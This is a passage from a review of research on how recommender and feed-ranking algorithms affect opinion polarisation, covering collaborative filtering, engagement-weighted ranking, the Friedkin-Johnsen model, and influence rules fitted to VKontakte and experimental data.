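Collaborative filtering recommends things that people with similar past choices have chosen. It can work much like matching by shared friends. Dandekar and colleagues study recommender algorithms that take random walks on a network linking people to the books they have bought. Two people who bought the same book are two steps apart in this network, as are two people with a friend in common in a social network.

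Another hypothetical example shows how such a walk can pick up political opinion. Kamal has bought a hunting guide and a history of football. Lena has bought both of these and a book against gun control. Marek has bought the football history, a cookbook and a book in favour of gun control. The algorithm walks from Kamal to one of his books, then to someone who bought it, then to one of that person's books, choosing at random each time. It has a 14% chance of reaching the book against gun control and a 6% chance of reaching the book in favour, although Kamal has never bought anything political.

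Before Kamal buys the book against gun control, the walk is 2.5 times as likely to lead to Lena as to Marek. If he buys it, the walk becomes four times as likely to lead to Lena, so her next political purchase is also more likely to reach him. The algorithm initially relied on a link between hunting and politics, but this purchase is a direct sign of Kamal's opinion.

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated this kind of feedback with film ratings from the MovieLens data set. After long exposure to the recommendations, users saw a much narrower range of films. A user could not easily escape this by changing only their own ratings, which is plausible because the recommendations also depend on everyone else's. But a narrower range of films doesn't necessarily mean a more polarised population, since two users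 might both end up watching only thrillers and so become more alike.

To connect narrow recommendations to opinions, a model needs a rule for how users influence each other. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024) let collaborative filtering determine who influences whom, while opinions change what the system recommends. They prove that the combined system settles down, and they derive a maximum number of opinion groups that depends on the recommender's settings. This supports the idea that a recommender's design can affect fragmentation, but a limit on the number of groups doesn't show how far apart they are.

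### Whether contacts or opinions divide first

Santos and colleagues argue that close-knit groups have to form before they can hold on to different opinions. Zhao and colleagues studied directly whether the network or opinions divide first, running their bounded-confidence model 36 times with each of 1,024 combinations of settings. Matching by opinion tended to divide the network before it divided opinions when opinions and contacts changed at similar speeds.

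Matching users by the accounts they had in common usually caused opinions to separate before the network did. Matching by opinion did the same in some populations where opinions changed much faster than contacts.

Even without personalisation, the speed of opinion change can determine whether opinions separate or the network divides first. Zhao and colleagues show two examples with random recommendations and the same chance of replacing a contact. When users moved 5% of the way towards the acceptable posts they saw at each step, opinions separated first. When they moved only 0.5% of the way, the network divided first, because users had time to change their contacts before they changed their minds. Researchers would therefore need to know how easily a real platform's users change their minds before attributing either order to its algorithm.

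In one check of Zhao and colleagues' model, matching users by common accounts produced 60% more closed triangles, in which two people connected to the same third person are also connected to each other, than random recommendations did. Other measures, including those of polarisation, hardly changed. This seems to contradict Santos and colleagues' findings, but the two models give users different choices. In Zhao and colleagues' model, users sort themselves by opinion when they follow and unfollow people, whatever the platform recommends. Its rule for how users influence each other also lacks the reinforcement that makes close-knit groups more extreme in Santos and colleagues' model.

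Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms could use opinion-based recommendations early in a debate, with content that is diverse but still acceptable to the user. Platforms could later switch to recommendations based on common accounts, to open up established echo chambers. This second step looks doubtful, because people with many accounts in common will mostly be on the same side in a network that has already divided, and strongly matching them would deepen the division.

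### When shared traits connect opponents

Some traits are unrelated to political opinion. If football fans are as likely to support the tax as to oppose it, an algorithm that matches people by their interest in football will show them a mix of opinions. But favouring similar people can't raise contacts across opinions above 50%, the level under random selection, because (2a − 1)² in the formula from the age example is never negative. To exceed 50%, the algorithm would have to favour people who differ. If the weights in the age example were swapped, so that posts from the other age group had a weight of 1 and posts from the user's own had 0.2, contacts across opinions would rise to 62%.

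Matching users by a shared interest such as football can still help when people are already divided. Suppose there are two equal camps, and only 20% of the posts in a user's feed come from the other camp. If the platform replaces a third of the feed with posts by football fans from across the whole population, that share rises to 30%. Under Franco and Couto's settings, this would be enough to end the division, because two equal camps can't last when the share is above about 27%.

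Shared interests may also make each contact more persuasive. In Axelrod's model with five features, two neighbours who differ only on politics interact 80% of the times they are selected, and one then adopts the other's politics. If they share only one feature, they interact 20% of the time and one copies any of the four features on which they differ, so the chance that they come to agree on politics is 5% each time they are selected. One shared interest is enough to prevent a permanent political boundary between neighbours, as long as they still share it when they next interact.

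It may not last, because interests in this model spread the same way opinions do. People on one side can gradually lose the tastes they shared with the other, as Gita did when both her friends gave up jazz. How friendships begin probably also matters. Keijzer and Mäs distinguish similarity that comes from opportunity, such as living nearby or having the same employer, from similarity that people seek out. Suggestions based on shared colleagues could cross political lines in a mixed workplace, but suggestions based on shared friends from a political group rarely would.

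*Cultural commons and cultural evolution* adds a tiny probability, ε, that neighbours with nothing in common interact. For two such neighbours in a row of n agents, the chance that one copies the other across the boundary between them is ε/n per step. With 100 agents and ε = 1%, this happens on average once in 10,000 steps, but a single copy gives them a shared feature, and from then on they interact in the usual way. In the simulations, this was enough to remove boundaries that would otherwise have been permanent.

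In Axelrod's model, contact always makes people more alike. But if opposing opinions repel people, football fans who learn each other's views on a tax might move further apart, unless having a sport in common softens their reaction. A model can represent this softening only if shared traits affect persuasion as well as contact. Gezha and Kozitsin's table of influence does this to a small extent, since a neutral user is more likely to adopt an extreme opinion from someone of the same type, but Gezha and Kozitsin assume the size of the difference.

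## Models in which the platform optimises engagement or agreement

In the models described so far, the researcher decides which users or posts the algorithm favours. Companies usually set a goal instead, such as more likes and comments, and let the algorithm find the content that achieves it. Such an algorithm can favour some opinions over others even without data on users' opinions, because some groups react to posts more often than others.

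### How reactions change what everyone sees

Ranking by popularity creates a feedback loop. Users react to the posts they see, their reactions move some posts up the ranking, and later users are more likely to see and react to those posts. For example, a balanced article about a new tax might get more clicks than an angry one but fewer likes. If likes carry enough weight, the angry article ranks first, so later visitors see it first and give it more clicks and likes.

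*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this loop mathematically. Users and articles each have a position on a left-right scale, and most are near the middle. Users arrive one at a time and see articles in order of popularity. Before clicking, they can tell only which side an article is on. Most prefer articles from their own side, and articles near the top get more clicks. After reading an article, a user may like or share it. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further amount that the platform chooses, called the reaction weight.

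Users react only to articles close to their own position, and those far from the middle react more often. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a user is willing to react at all is:

1 − exp(−z²/2)

Here z is the user's distance from the middle, in standard deviations. The chance of reacting is zero in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. The number of users falls with distance from the middle while their chance of reacting rises, so the expected number of reactions peaks about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the middle. A high reaction weight therefore raises articles near those two positions in the ranking and lowers moderate ones.

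Germano and colleagues compared this population with one in which everyone is equally willing to react. They measured polarisation as the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning users read, and misinformation as the average distance between the articles people read and the truth.

| Who reacts | Reaction weight | Polarisation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people far from the middle | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
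| Mostly people far from the middle | 100 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Everyone equally | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Everyone equally | 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The same change in the algorithm therefore has opposite effects depending on who reacts. When everyone is equally willing to react, most reactions come from the moderate majority and move moderate articles up the ranking. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which people at both ends of the political spectrum shared a disproportionate amount of political news, but not of sport or entertainment news. If the model is right, rewarding reactions should polarise what people read about politics but not about sport.

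The result on misinformation depends on the truth lying near the middle of public opinion. When most people are wrong about a question, an article far from the middle might be accurate. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that their results may change if the truth is far from the line that divides the two sides.

Opinions are fixed in this model. Germano and colleagues assume that people would move towards what they read, in which case reading more extreme articles would make their opinions more extreme. With a high reaction weight, users also see more extreme articles from the other side, which could make their opponents seem more extreme than they are.

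The model also has no social network. Germano and colleagues point to simulations by Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi that include one. The simulations compare recommenders optimised for engagement in a population whose members post and share content and whose connections change over time.

### Personalised popularity and a tax on likes

In an extension of the model, the platform keeps one popularity ranking for left-leaning users and another for right-leaning users. Clicks and reactions from the other side count for less in each ranking, and under full personalisation they count for nothing. Germano and colleagues find that personalisation raises both engagement and polarisation, regardless of which users react. The rise in polarisation is almost automatic, because polarisation is measured as the gap between what the two sides read. Personalisation has no effect on misinformation, because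 it mostly replaces clicks on the other side's articles with clicks on equally distant articles from the user's own side.

They also propose an "engagement tax" on every like or share. The platform in the model values clicks and reactions equally, so with a tax of τ (tau) per reaction it tries to maximise:

clicks + reactions − τ × reactions

Germano and colleagues conclude that the higher the tax, the less weight the platform will give to reactions. But their own assumptions imply a sudden switch when the tax passes 1. Each user in the model clicks on exactly one article, so the number of clicks is fixed, and the only part of its payoff the platform can change is (1 − τ) × reactions, where τ is the tax. The platform would therefore maximise reactions if the tax were below 1 and minimise them if it were above 1. Real platforms might respond more gradually if they had other reasons to limit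 reactions, such as advertisers who dislike polarising content.

*Ranking for Engagement* (2025), an earlier working paper by the same authors, suggests taxing reactions only on subjects such as politics or health. It also warns that platforms might respond to the tax by personalising their rankings more, so a regulator might have to control personalisation too.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update began giving more weight to shares, comments and other reactions. Germano and colleagues treat the update as a real-world increase in the reaction weight and use surveys to look for its effects.

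In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after the update, using 26,558 survey responses collected between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the update, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate positions of centre-left, centre and centre-right. Afterwards, this share rose by about 5 percentage points more among internet users than among others. Affective polarisation, which they estimated from people's stated chances of voting for each party, also rose more among internet users, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the working paper's table, although its text gives 0.9.

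The American data allowed a closer comparison because respondents reported which social media they used. The share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative was 19% before the update. After the update, it rose by 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other platforms, depending on the statistical controls.

These results fit the model, but other explanations are possible. The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and the effect on ideology appeared only from the third month after the update, soon after the general election of March 2018. Germano and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they left out the months before the election, but the election result itself could still have affected internet users differently. In the United States, they had only three survey waves before the update and three after it, spread over three and a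 half years, so it is hard to tell whether Facebook users were already following a different trend. The update also made feeds more personalised, so even a real effect of the update might not come from the reaction weight.

Randomised experiments on Facebook in 2020 found that ranking had no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues attribute this partly to the experiments being short and changing the feeds of only a small share of users.

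### An experiment in which users changed the ranking

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested a similar model on people.

They began by measuring how people behave when the ranking doesn't respond to them. They showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles on four subjects: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The articles in each list covered the same event and appeared in random order, with two from each of five political positions. Participants chose one article to read and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

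Each step up the list multiplied an article's chance of a click by about 1.09, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. About half of the participants on the far left and far right said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30% to 40% of the others. This difference is much smaller than in Germano and colleagues' formula, where people in the middle never react, so their simulations probably overstate how much a higher reaction weight polarises what people read. When D'Ignazi and colleagues ran simulations with the measured rates, personalisation had a larger effect than the reaction weight.

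D'Ignazi and colleagues then recruited 1,534 people for an experiment with rankings that changed after every visit. One algorithm counted only clicks and showed everyone the same ranking. The other counted each like or share as 100 extra clicks and kept separate rankings for left, centre and right. They ran each algorithm three times for each topic, with about 253 visits per run. The table gives the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

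| Article | Shared ranking, clicks only | Personalised ranking, left users | Personalised ranking, right users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Far right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

The shared ranking usually put centrist articles near the top. With the personalised ranking, left-leaning users mostly saw moderate-left articles first, and right-leaning users saw far-right ones first. Clicks on the most extreme articles from a user's own side rose by about 20% on both left and right, while clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%.

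The participants leaned slightly left, and the shared ranking placed right-wing articles near the bottom for everyone, including right-wing users. Some of the shift in what right-wing users read may therefore have happened because they no longer shared a ranking with a left-leaning majority.

The experiment shows that this kind of loop can change what people choose to read within a few hundred visits. But D'Ignazi and colleagues changed the reaction weight and personalisation together, so only their simulations separate the two effects. They also measured clicks rather than changes of opinion. Extremism rose significantly on every subject except climate change, and polarisation rose on every subject except gender policies. The significance tests treated each click as independent, even though earlier participants' clicks had determined what later participants saw. With only three runs per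 algorithm on each subject, the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

### Ranking the comments under a post

Comments can create a similar loop within a single discussion. In the model from *Opinion Formation in Online Public Debates Structured in Information Cascades* (2023), a news outlet publishes a post with a fixed opinion. At each step, a random agent reads the post and then some of the comments, in an order set by the ranking algorithm, for example with the most-liked comments first.

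Each comment may change the agent's opinion, with probabilities from a table like Kozitsin's. The agent may then like the comment, reply to it, or both. Agents mostly like comments they agree with, but may also reply to ones they reject. The model can also make a comment more persuasive as it collects likes, with each extra like adding less than the one before.

In the simulations, agents spread their own opinion extremely effectively by replying to opponents, while liking comments had only a tiny effect. This is probably because a reply puts another statement of the agent's opinion in front of later readers, whereas a like only supports a comment that is already there. Likes might matter more in a long discussion where people read only the first few comments. A comment that started outside those few would get no likes and might never move up.

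The result is consistent with the work of Germano and colleagues, who studied how much a platform rewards reactions rather than which reactions help a user's cause. It also suggests that disagreement can increase engagement. Facebook's comment ranking, for example, uses predictions of whether a comment will draw meaningful replies, and some of those replies will come from opponents.

### When friends and the feed pull in different directions

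Other models assume that a platform gets the most engagement by showing people opinions close to their own. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), the platform shows each user news from the outlet closest to their current opinion. Influence from friends brings users' opinions closer together, while news from the outlets moves them further apart.

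Suppose there are two friends, one on the left and one on the right, and two outlets at −1 and 1. Each friend's opinion changes at this rate:

a × (friend's opinion − own opinion) + b × (outlet's opinion − own opinion)

Here a is the strength of the friend's influence and b is the strength of the platform's. If the friends start equally far from the middle, they settle at −b/(b + 2a) and b/(b + 2a). If the two influences are equally strong, they settle at −1/3 and 1/3. If the platform's is four times as strong as the friend's, they settle at −2/3 and 2/3.

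Two friends who start at −0.1 and 0.1 therefore move apart in both cases, even though each only moves towards what they see. Dandekar and colleagues proved that this can't happen when users only average each other's opinions. It happens here because the outlets are more extreme than the users and never change position.

The friends can reach consensus instead if they start at unequal distances from the middle. Suppose they start at −0.2 and 1, and each influences the other three times as strongly as the platform does. The left-leaning friend soon crosses the middle, so the platform starts showing that person the right-wing outlet too. Both then move to 1, so they agree on a more extreme position than their initial average of 0.4.

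Candogan and colleagues prove that two large groups behave much like this pair if the network is dense enough. Consensus is likely when the platform is weak and the groups have many links between them, while a strong platform makes lasting disagreement likely. The same pattern appeared in their simulations on a network of American political blogs.

### Reducing disagreement can increase polarisation

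A company might also try to spare its users arguments by showing them fewer people they disagree with. The Friedkin-Johnsen model is useful for studying this goal. It gives each person a fixed inner opinion and an expressed opinion that changes through contact with others. People repeatedly update their expressed opinions with this rule, as set out by Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*:

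new expressed opinion = (inner opinion + sum of w × contact's expressed opinion) / (1 + sum of w)

Each link's weight, w, represents how strongly that contact influences the person. The fixed inner opinions keep people from agreeing completely, however long they talk.

Suppose Ana's inner opinion is −1, Ben's is 1, and the link between them has weight w. By symmetry, if Ben's expressed opinion settles at z, Ana's settles at −z. Ben's opinion must satisfy z = (1 − wz)/(1 + w), which gives z = 1/(1 + 2w). With w = 1, Ana settles at −1/3 and Ben at 1/3. This is the same result as for two friends and two outlets of equal strength, with the inner opinions in place of the outlets.

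Researchers who use this model often measure disagreement and polarisation. To calculate disagreement, they square the difference between the expressed opinions at the two ends of each link, multiply it by the link's weight, and add up the results for all links. When the average opinion is 0, polarisation is the sum of the squared expressed opinions. For Ana and Ben, disagreement is 4w/(1 + 2w)² and polarisation is 2/(1 + 2w)².

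| Link weight w | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Polarisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 and 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.33 and 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

If the platform cuts the link, from w = 1 to w = 0, disagreement falls from 4/9 to 0 because Ana and Ben no longer see each other. A platform that tracked only disagreement would count this as a success, but polarisation rises from 2/9 to 2 because nothing now moderates what either of them says.

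A better way to reduce disagreement is to strengthen the link by raising w from 1 to 2, which brings Ana's and Ben's opinions closer together and so reduces polarisation too. But a platform that considers only current opinions would not find this solution, because with opinions at −1/3 and 1/3, reducing w from 1 to 0.8 immediately lowers disagreement from 0.44 to 0.36. Ana and Ben then drift back towards their inner opinions, and disagreement rises to 0.47, higher than before the change. This gives the platform even more reason to weaken the link, and if it keeps doing so it will eventually cut it.

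Even a platform that anticipates how opinions will respond can go wrong if it makes only small changes. Disagreement is highest at a link strength of w = 0.5, so small changes that reduce disagreement strengthen a link above that value but weaken one below it until contact ends. In this example, a platform that avoids disagreement is therefore most likely to separate people who already have little influence on each other.

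In this model, polarisation rises only because cutting links removes a moderating influence. Cutting links can't make anyone more extreme than their inner opinion, because the model has no reinforcement.

Chitra and Musco (2020), among others, have used the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study the effects of link recommendations. For Ana and Ben, one remedy is to include polarisation in the platform's goal. The sum of disagreement and polarisation is 2/(1 + 2w), which always falls as the link gets stronger, so a platform minimising the sum would never cut the link. Another is to set a minimum amount of contact. If the platform could not reduce w below 0.5, polarisation would never exceed 0.5.

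### Changing the topics in a timeline

Platforms control what appears in a timeline but rarely control the strength of individual friendships, so Zhou and colleagues use topics to work out how a timeline connects people. They calculate this from the share of each user's timeline that each topic takes up and the share of the recommended posts on each topic that each user wrote.

Suppose 40% of Nadia's recommended posts are about the tax and 60% are about gardening. If Omar wrote 5% of the recommended posts on the tax and 1% of those on gardening, his share of her recommendations is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. If the platform changes the mix to 30% tax and 70% gardening, his share falls to 2.2%. Zhou and colleagues turn these shares into links and add them to the network of who follows whom. They make the links work in both directions because they assume that people also adapt what they write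 to their audience.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the mix of topics in users' timelines to minimise the sum of disagreement and polarisation. It can't change any topic's share of a user's timeline by more than a set amount, so that recommendations stay relevant. They tested it on 27 real-world datasets and report that it reduced the sum effectively.

Besides the topics and authors, the platform has to know every user's inner opinion, which it can't observe directly. It could infer these opinions from what users express, but only if it knew how strongly they all influenced each other, including offline. Zhou and colleagues don't estimate how much engagement the platform would lose. They use the limit on changes to each topic as a proxy, but a change of 10 percentage points might bother one user and go unnoticed by another.

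Two features of the model make its results hard to apply to a real feed. Each user has a single opinion, so Omar's gardening posts pull Nadia towards his political views as strongly as his posts about the tax do. The recommendations also add links without replacing any. In any network, as with Ana and Ben, stronger links can't increase the sum of disagreement and polarisation. By this measure, even a timeline of only like-minded posts would therefore look harmless or helpful compared with no recommendations. Researchers can use the model to find which of two timelines is better, but not to show that ranking has done damage overall.

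### A recommender that considers a user's social circle

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models content creators as well as users. Creators gradually adapt to the users who watch them, while users respond to creators, their own social circle and their initial opinions. If the recommender gives users the content closest to their current opinions, the creators form clusters, because each creator moves towards an audience that the algorithm chose for already agreeing with that creator.

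The alternative recommender sets a target opinion for each user and picks the creators closest to that target. The target depends on the people who can influence the user through up to d connections, so d = 1 covers direct contacts and d = 2 also covers the people who influence those contacts. Increasing d reduces the number of clusters but makes users less satisfied.

This recommender requires data on each user's current opinion on every topic and on who influences whom. Schüepp and colleagues do account for lost user satisfaction, which they measure as the distance between a user's opinion and the content shown. If a user at 0.8 gets content at 0.5 instead of a perfect match, satisfaction is 0.3 lower at that step. By this definition, opinions that differ from the user's own always lower satisfaction. This may underestimate engagement, since people also click on and reply to posts they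 disagree with.

Like a simple count of clusters, the measure of clustering doesn't show how far apart the groups are. It compares each user's average distance to others in the same cluster with their average distance to the nearest other cluster, so it would stay the same if every distance shrank to a tenth of its size.

### Steering everyone towards one opinion

A platform could also pursue agreement by choosing an opinion and trying to bring everyone to it. In Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), *On personal recommendations in social networks*, users combine their contacts' opinions with a recommendation from the platform. The further a recommendation is from a user's opinion, the less the user accepts it.

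If the platform recommends the same opinion to everyone, recommending one further from their current views can move them less. Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0 and the platform wants to move them to 1. At one of the sensitivity settings in Grünter and colleagues' paper, recommending 0.7 eventually brings the whole group to 0.7, but recommending 1 leaves the group at about 0.02, because the message is too far from what people already think. They calculate that, at this setting, a second stable outcome, far from the recommendation, appears once the recommended opinion passes about 0.78.

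This result depends on how the model treats rejection. A user who rejects a recommendation moves towards 0 instead of keeping their opinion, and this pull holds the group there. If distant messages moved users even very slightly towards the target, repeating them would eventually bring everyone to it.

Grünter and colleagues also prove that the platform can reach the target by giving each user a personal recommendation that changes as their opinion does. The platform must know each user's current opinion and how readily they reject distant ones. If it knows only a range for this readiness, it can plan for the most sensitive user in that range and still bring everyone to the target.

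## Models fitted to data from real users

Grünter and colleagues' platform needs a value for how readily users reject distant opinions, but most modellers simply choose such values. A few have estimated them from changes in real users' opinions or from experiments. Others have adjusted a model until its simulated opinions resembled those on a real platform.

### Changes of opinion on VKontakte

In *Linking theory and empirics*, Kozitsin used the accounts of about 1.6 million VKontakte users to estimate a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each change of opinion after a meeting. According to Kozitsin's *Opinion Dynamics of Online Social Network Users* (2021), a program scored each user's attitude to President Putin from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly supportive) in February, July and December 2018, based on the public pages and bloggers the user followed. A change of opinion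 in these data is therefore a change in the accounts someone follows. A score near the middle can belong to a moderate, to someone who follows political accounts on both sides, or to someone who follows no political accounts.

Kozitsin sorted the scores into three bands and treated the average opinion of a user's friends as the source. The table shows where users in each band stood about five months later.

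| User in February | Friends' average | Opposed in July | Neutral in July | Supportive in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Opposed | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Opposed | Neutral | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Opposed | Supportive | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Opposed | 3.9% | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.1% | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| Neutral | Supportive | 2.0% | 94.4% | 3.6% |
| Supportive | Opposed | 0.1% | 8.2% | 91.6% |
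| Supportive | Neutral | 0.1% | 7.0% | 92.9% |
| Supportive | Supportive | 0.1% | 5.4% | 94.5% |

Opponents of Putin moved to neutral more than twice as often when their friends supported him as when their friends also opposed him. But users also left opinions that their friends shared. A neutral user with neutral friends had a 3.1% chance of leaving the middle band. Some may have wanted to stand out or reacted to the news. Others may not have changed their minds, because following one new page can push a score across the boundary between bands.

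### Why blocking made friends less alike

Kozitsin used the matrix to simulate 2,000 agents on artificial networks. Friends became more alike than chance would predict, but less alike than on VKontakte. With ten opinion bands instead of three, assortativity reached only about 0.07, compared with 0.14 in the VKontakte data.

Kozitsin therefore added the blocking rule described earlier and a rule for replacing friends. If the algorithm allows a meeting between friends with distant opinions, the recipient may replace the friend with someone whose opinion is closer, and then the original friend has no influence.

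Replacing friends raised assortativity, to about 0.5 at most. Blocking meetings between distant users lowered it, to zero when the algorithm blocked every such meeting. Both rules raised polarisation slightly. Kozitsin's measure of polarisation, the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of users, can range from 0 to 1 and stayed between about 0.40 and 0.51.

The table shows why hiding disagreement makes friends less alike. Suppose two friends both oppose Putin. Each time they meet, the recipient has a 4% chance of moving to neutral. Meetings between like-minded friends can therefore separate them, and only meetings between people who differ can bring them closer. A neutral user joins the opponents after 3.9% of meetings with an opponent, but after only 2.1% of meetings with another neutral user. If the algorithm blocks all meetings across opinions, like-minded friends still drift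 apart, and once they differ they no longer have the meetings that could bring them back together.

Polarisation, by contrast, rises because the model drops blocked meetings instead of replacing them, as with the matrix F. The next table shows how much this matters. It gives the long-run shares from the mean-field equation for the three-band matrix when the algorithm blocks every meeting between users in different bands.

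| | Opposed | Neutral | Supportive | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 27% | 61% | 12% | 0.61 |
| Blocked meetings lost | 34% | 46% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Blocked meetings replaced by like-minded ones | 31% | 58% | 11% | 0.61 |

When blocked meetings are not replaced, supporters can respond only to other supporters, who are scarce, so they have few meetings and rarely change their minds. Neutral users still meet each other often and keep moving to both sides. When every recipient has a meeting, this imbalance disappears and polarisation does not change. Real feeds replace the posts they hide, so the increase in polarisation in Kozitsin's simulations is weak evidence that personalisation polarises people.

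### How well the data determine the fit

Kozitsin's three-band model matched VKontakte well when users replaced distant friends with probability 0.2 and the algorithm blocked distant pairs with probability 0.1. The simulation began with 7% of agents opposed, 79% neutral and 14% supportive. After about 17,000 steps, it simultaneously came close to the real values for the share of users in each band, assortativity (0.106) and polarisation (0.575).

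These data give little evidence of how much VKontakte's algorithm filtered. Blocking probabilities of 0 and 0.2 fitted only a little worse than 0.1, so the fit is compatible with no filtering. Changing the rate of friend replacement did produce a clear mismatch, but that result depends on the transition matrix being right. In a version of the model with two opinion bands, Kozitsin lowered by two percentage points the chance that users abandon an opinion their source shares. On highly clustered networks, this change produced enough assortativity without any blocking or replacement of friends. A small error in measuring opinions could therefore be mistaken for users dropping friends who disagree.

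The matrix also comes from users whose feeds VKontakte had already filtered. Suppose that 10% of opponents would change their minds if they saw a supporter's posts, but the platform hides the posts from half of them. In the data, only 5% will change their minds. If a modeller then adds 50% blocking to the simulation, the rate falls to 2.5%, because the simulation applies the filter a second time. Kozitsin acknowledges the problem and assumes, for simplicity, that the matrix does not depend on filtering or on changes of friends. A more faithful method would search for a matrix that reproduces the observed changes after the simulated algorithm has filtered the posts.

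There is a similar mismatch in the sources of influence, because Kozitsin measured the average opinion of all a user's friends, while the simulated agents respond to one friend at a time. A user whose two friends are a fierce supporter and a fierce opponent counts as having neutral friends, although they may never see a neutral post.

Long-run forecasts are also fragile. When Kozitsin re-estimated the matrix from the changes between July and December, the predicted long-run share of neutral users fell from 57% to 53%. The influence rule shifts too much within a year to support forecasts over decades.

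### Age, gender and shared friends

The matrix treats all users with the same opinion alike. *The Effects of Individuals' Opinion and Non-Opinion Characteristics* (Gezha and Kozitsin, 2023) tested whether other traits also affect influence. It followed 27,861 VKontakte users in one city from March to September 2019 and measured how far each user's opinion moved towards or away from each friend's.

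The distance between the two opinions was the best predictor, followed by the user's own opinion. Users moved towards a friend slightly more if the two were close in age or had many friends in common, and women moved slightly less than men. These effects were much weaker than those of opinion. Neither the user's number of friends nor whether the two friends were of the same gender made a significant difference.

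Gezha and Kozitsin then compared two simulations on the real friendship network. One used a single transition matrix, while the other used eight, for different combinations of age gap, shared friends and the recipient's gender. Both began with 45% of users on the left, 47% neutral and 8% on the right.

| Simulation | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Opinions and other traits | 35% | 46% | 19% |
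| Opinions and other traits, users shuffled around the network | 40% | 45% | 15% |

Adding the traits changed the forecast by only a point or two. Shuffling the users so that friends no longer resembled each other changed it more, though shuffling had no effect on the shares when the model left out the traits. Algorithms that match people by age or shared friends change which kinds of people meet, and the effects of this can add up even if such traits barely alter how persuasive one meeting is. This would happen slowly, since the simulated population took more than 30 years to settle, by the paper's conversion of steps into time.

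The effects are uncertain. The analysis used 390,149 user-friend pairs, an average of 14 per user, but each user contributed only one change of opinion. Treating these pairs as independent makes the results look more precise than they are, as the paper partly concedes.

Measurement error could also explain part of the effect of distance. If the program wrongly scores a moderate as an extreme opponent in March, the September score will probably be closer to the middle. That change also moves the score toward most of the user's friends, so the correction looks like their influence. The error is largest for users who seem furthest from their friends, and the study found the strongest movement among these users.

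### An influence rule from an experiment

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by deciding what people read. For *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache used Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. Participants marked their opinions on development aid and on government tax deals with multinationals. On each topic, they then read a screenshot of a 100- to 200-word Facebook post that the researchers had written, and marked their opinion again. They also estimated the post author's opinion.

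The researchers fitted this rule to the answers, where d is the author's perceived opinion minus the reader's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in opinion = α × d − β × |d| × d

The first term moves the reader towards the post. The second weakens that movement as the distance grows and eventually reverses it. With β = 0, the rule is plain assimilation. The estimates were α = 0.21 and β = 0.26, which imply these movements:

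| Distance from the post | Movement, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.1% towards |
| 0.4 | 4.2% towards |
| 0.6 | 3.2% towards |
| 0.8 | 0.1% towards |
| 1.0 | 5.0% away |

Repulsion therefore begins only when reader and author are about 80% of the scale apart. This is weak evidence of repulsion, because the estimate of β was very uncertain and a simpler rule without the second term predicted the answers equally well.

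The moral language of a post mattered more than its distance from the reader's opinion. The researchers wrote some posts in terms of harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and others in terms of loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. When the language suited the reader's politics, the fitted model predicted that the reader would move towards the post at any distance. It predicted that very right-wing readers would move away from posts written in terms of harm and fairness, even if they already agreed with them. So a feed that selects posts only by opinion could still repel people by the posts' wording.

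Only 62 participants answered again a week later. Their views had, if anything, moved further towards those in the posts, and the effect of moral language had largely disappeared.

In a second study, 272 new participants read short posts written by people from the first study, each labelled with its writer's preferred party. These posts were closer to what a real feed contains, and they had no detectable effect. Opinions changed about as much among people who had read a post as in a control group that had read nothing on the topic.

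### Putting the estimates back into the simulation

The researchers put the first study's estimates into their simulation of 50 agents who hear only from those closest to them in opinion. They drew new values of α and β for every meeting to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. Over 10,000 runs, opinions ended closer together when each agent could hear from more of the population. Reducing personalisation would therefore reduce polarisation, as Dorsey's view of filter bubbles implies and contrary to Zuckerberg's warning about opposing articles.

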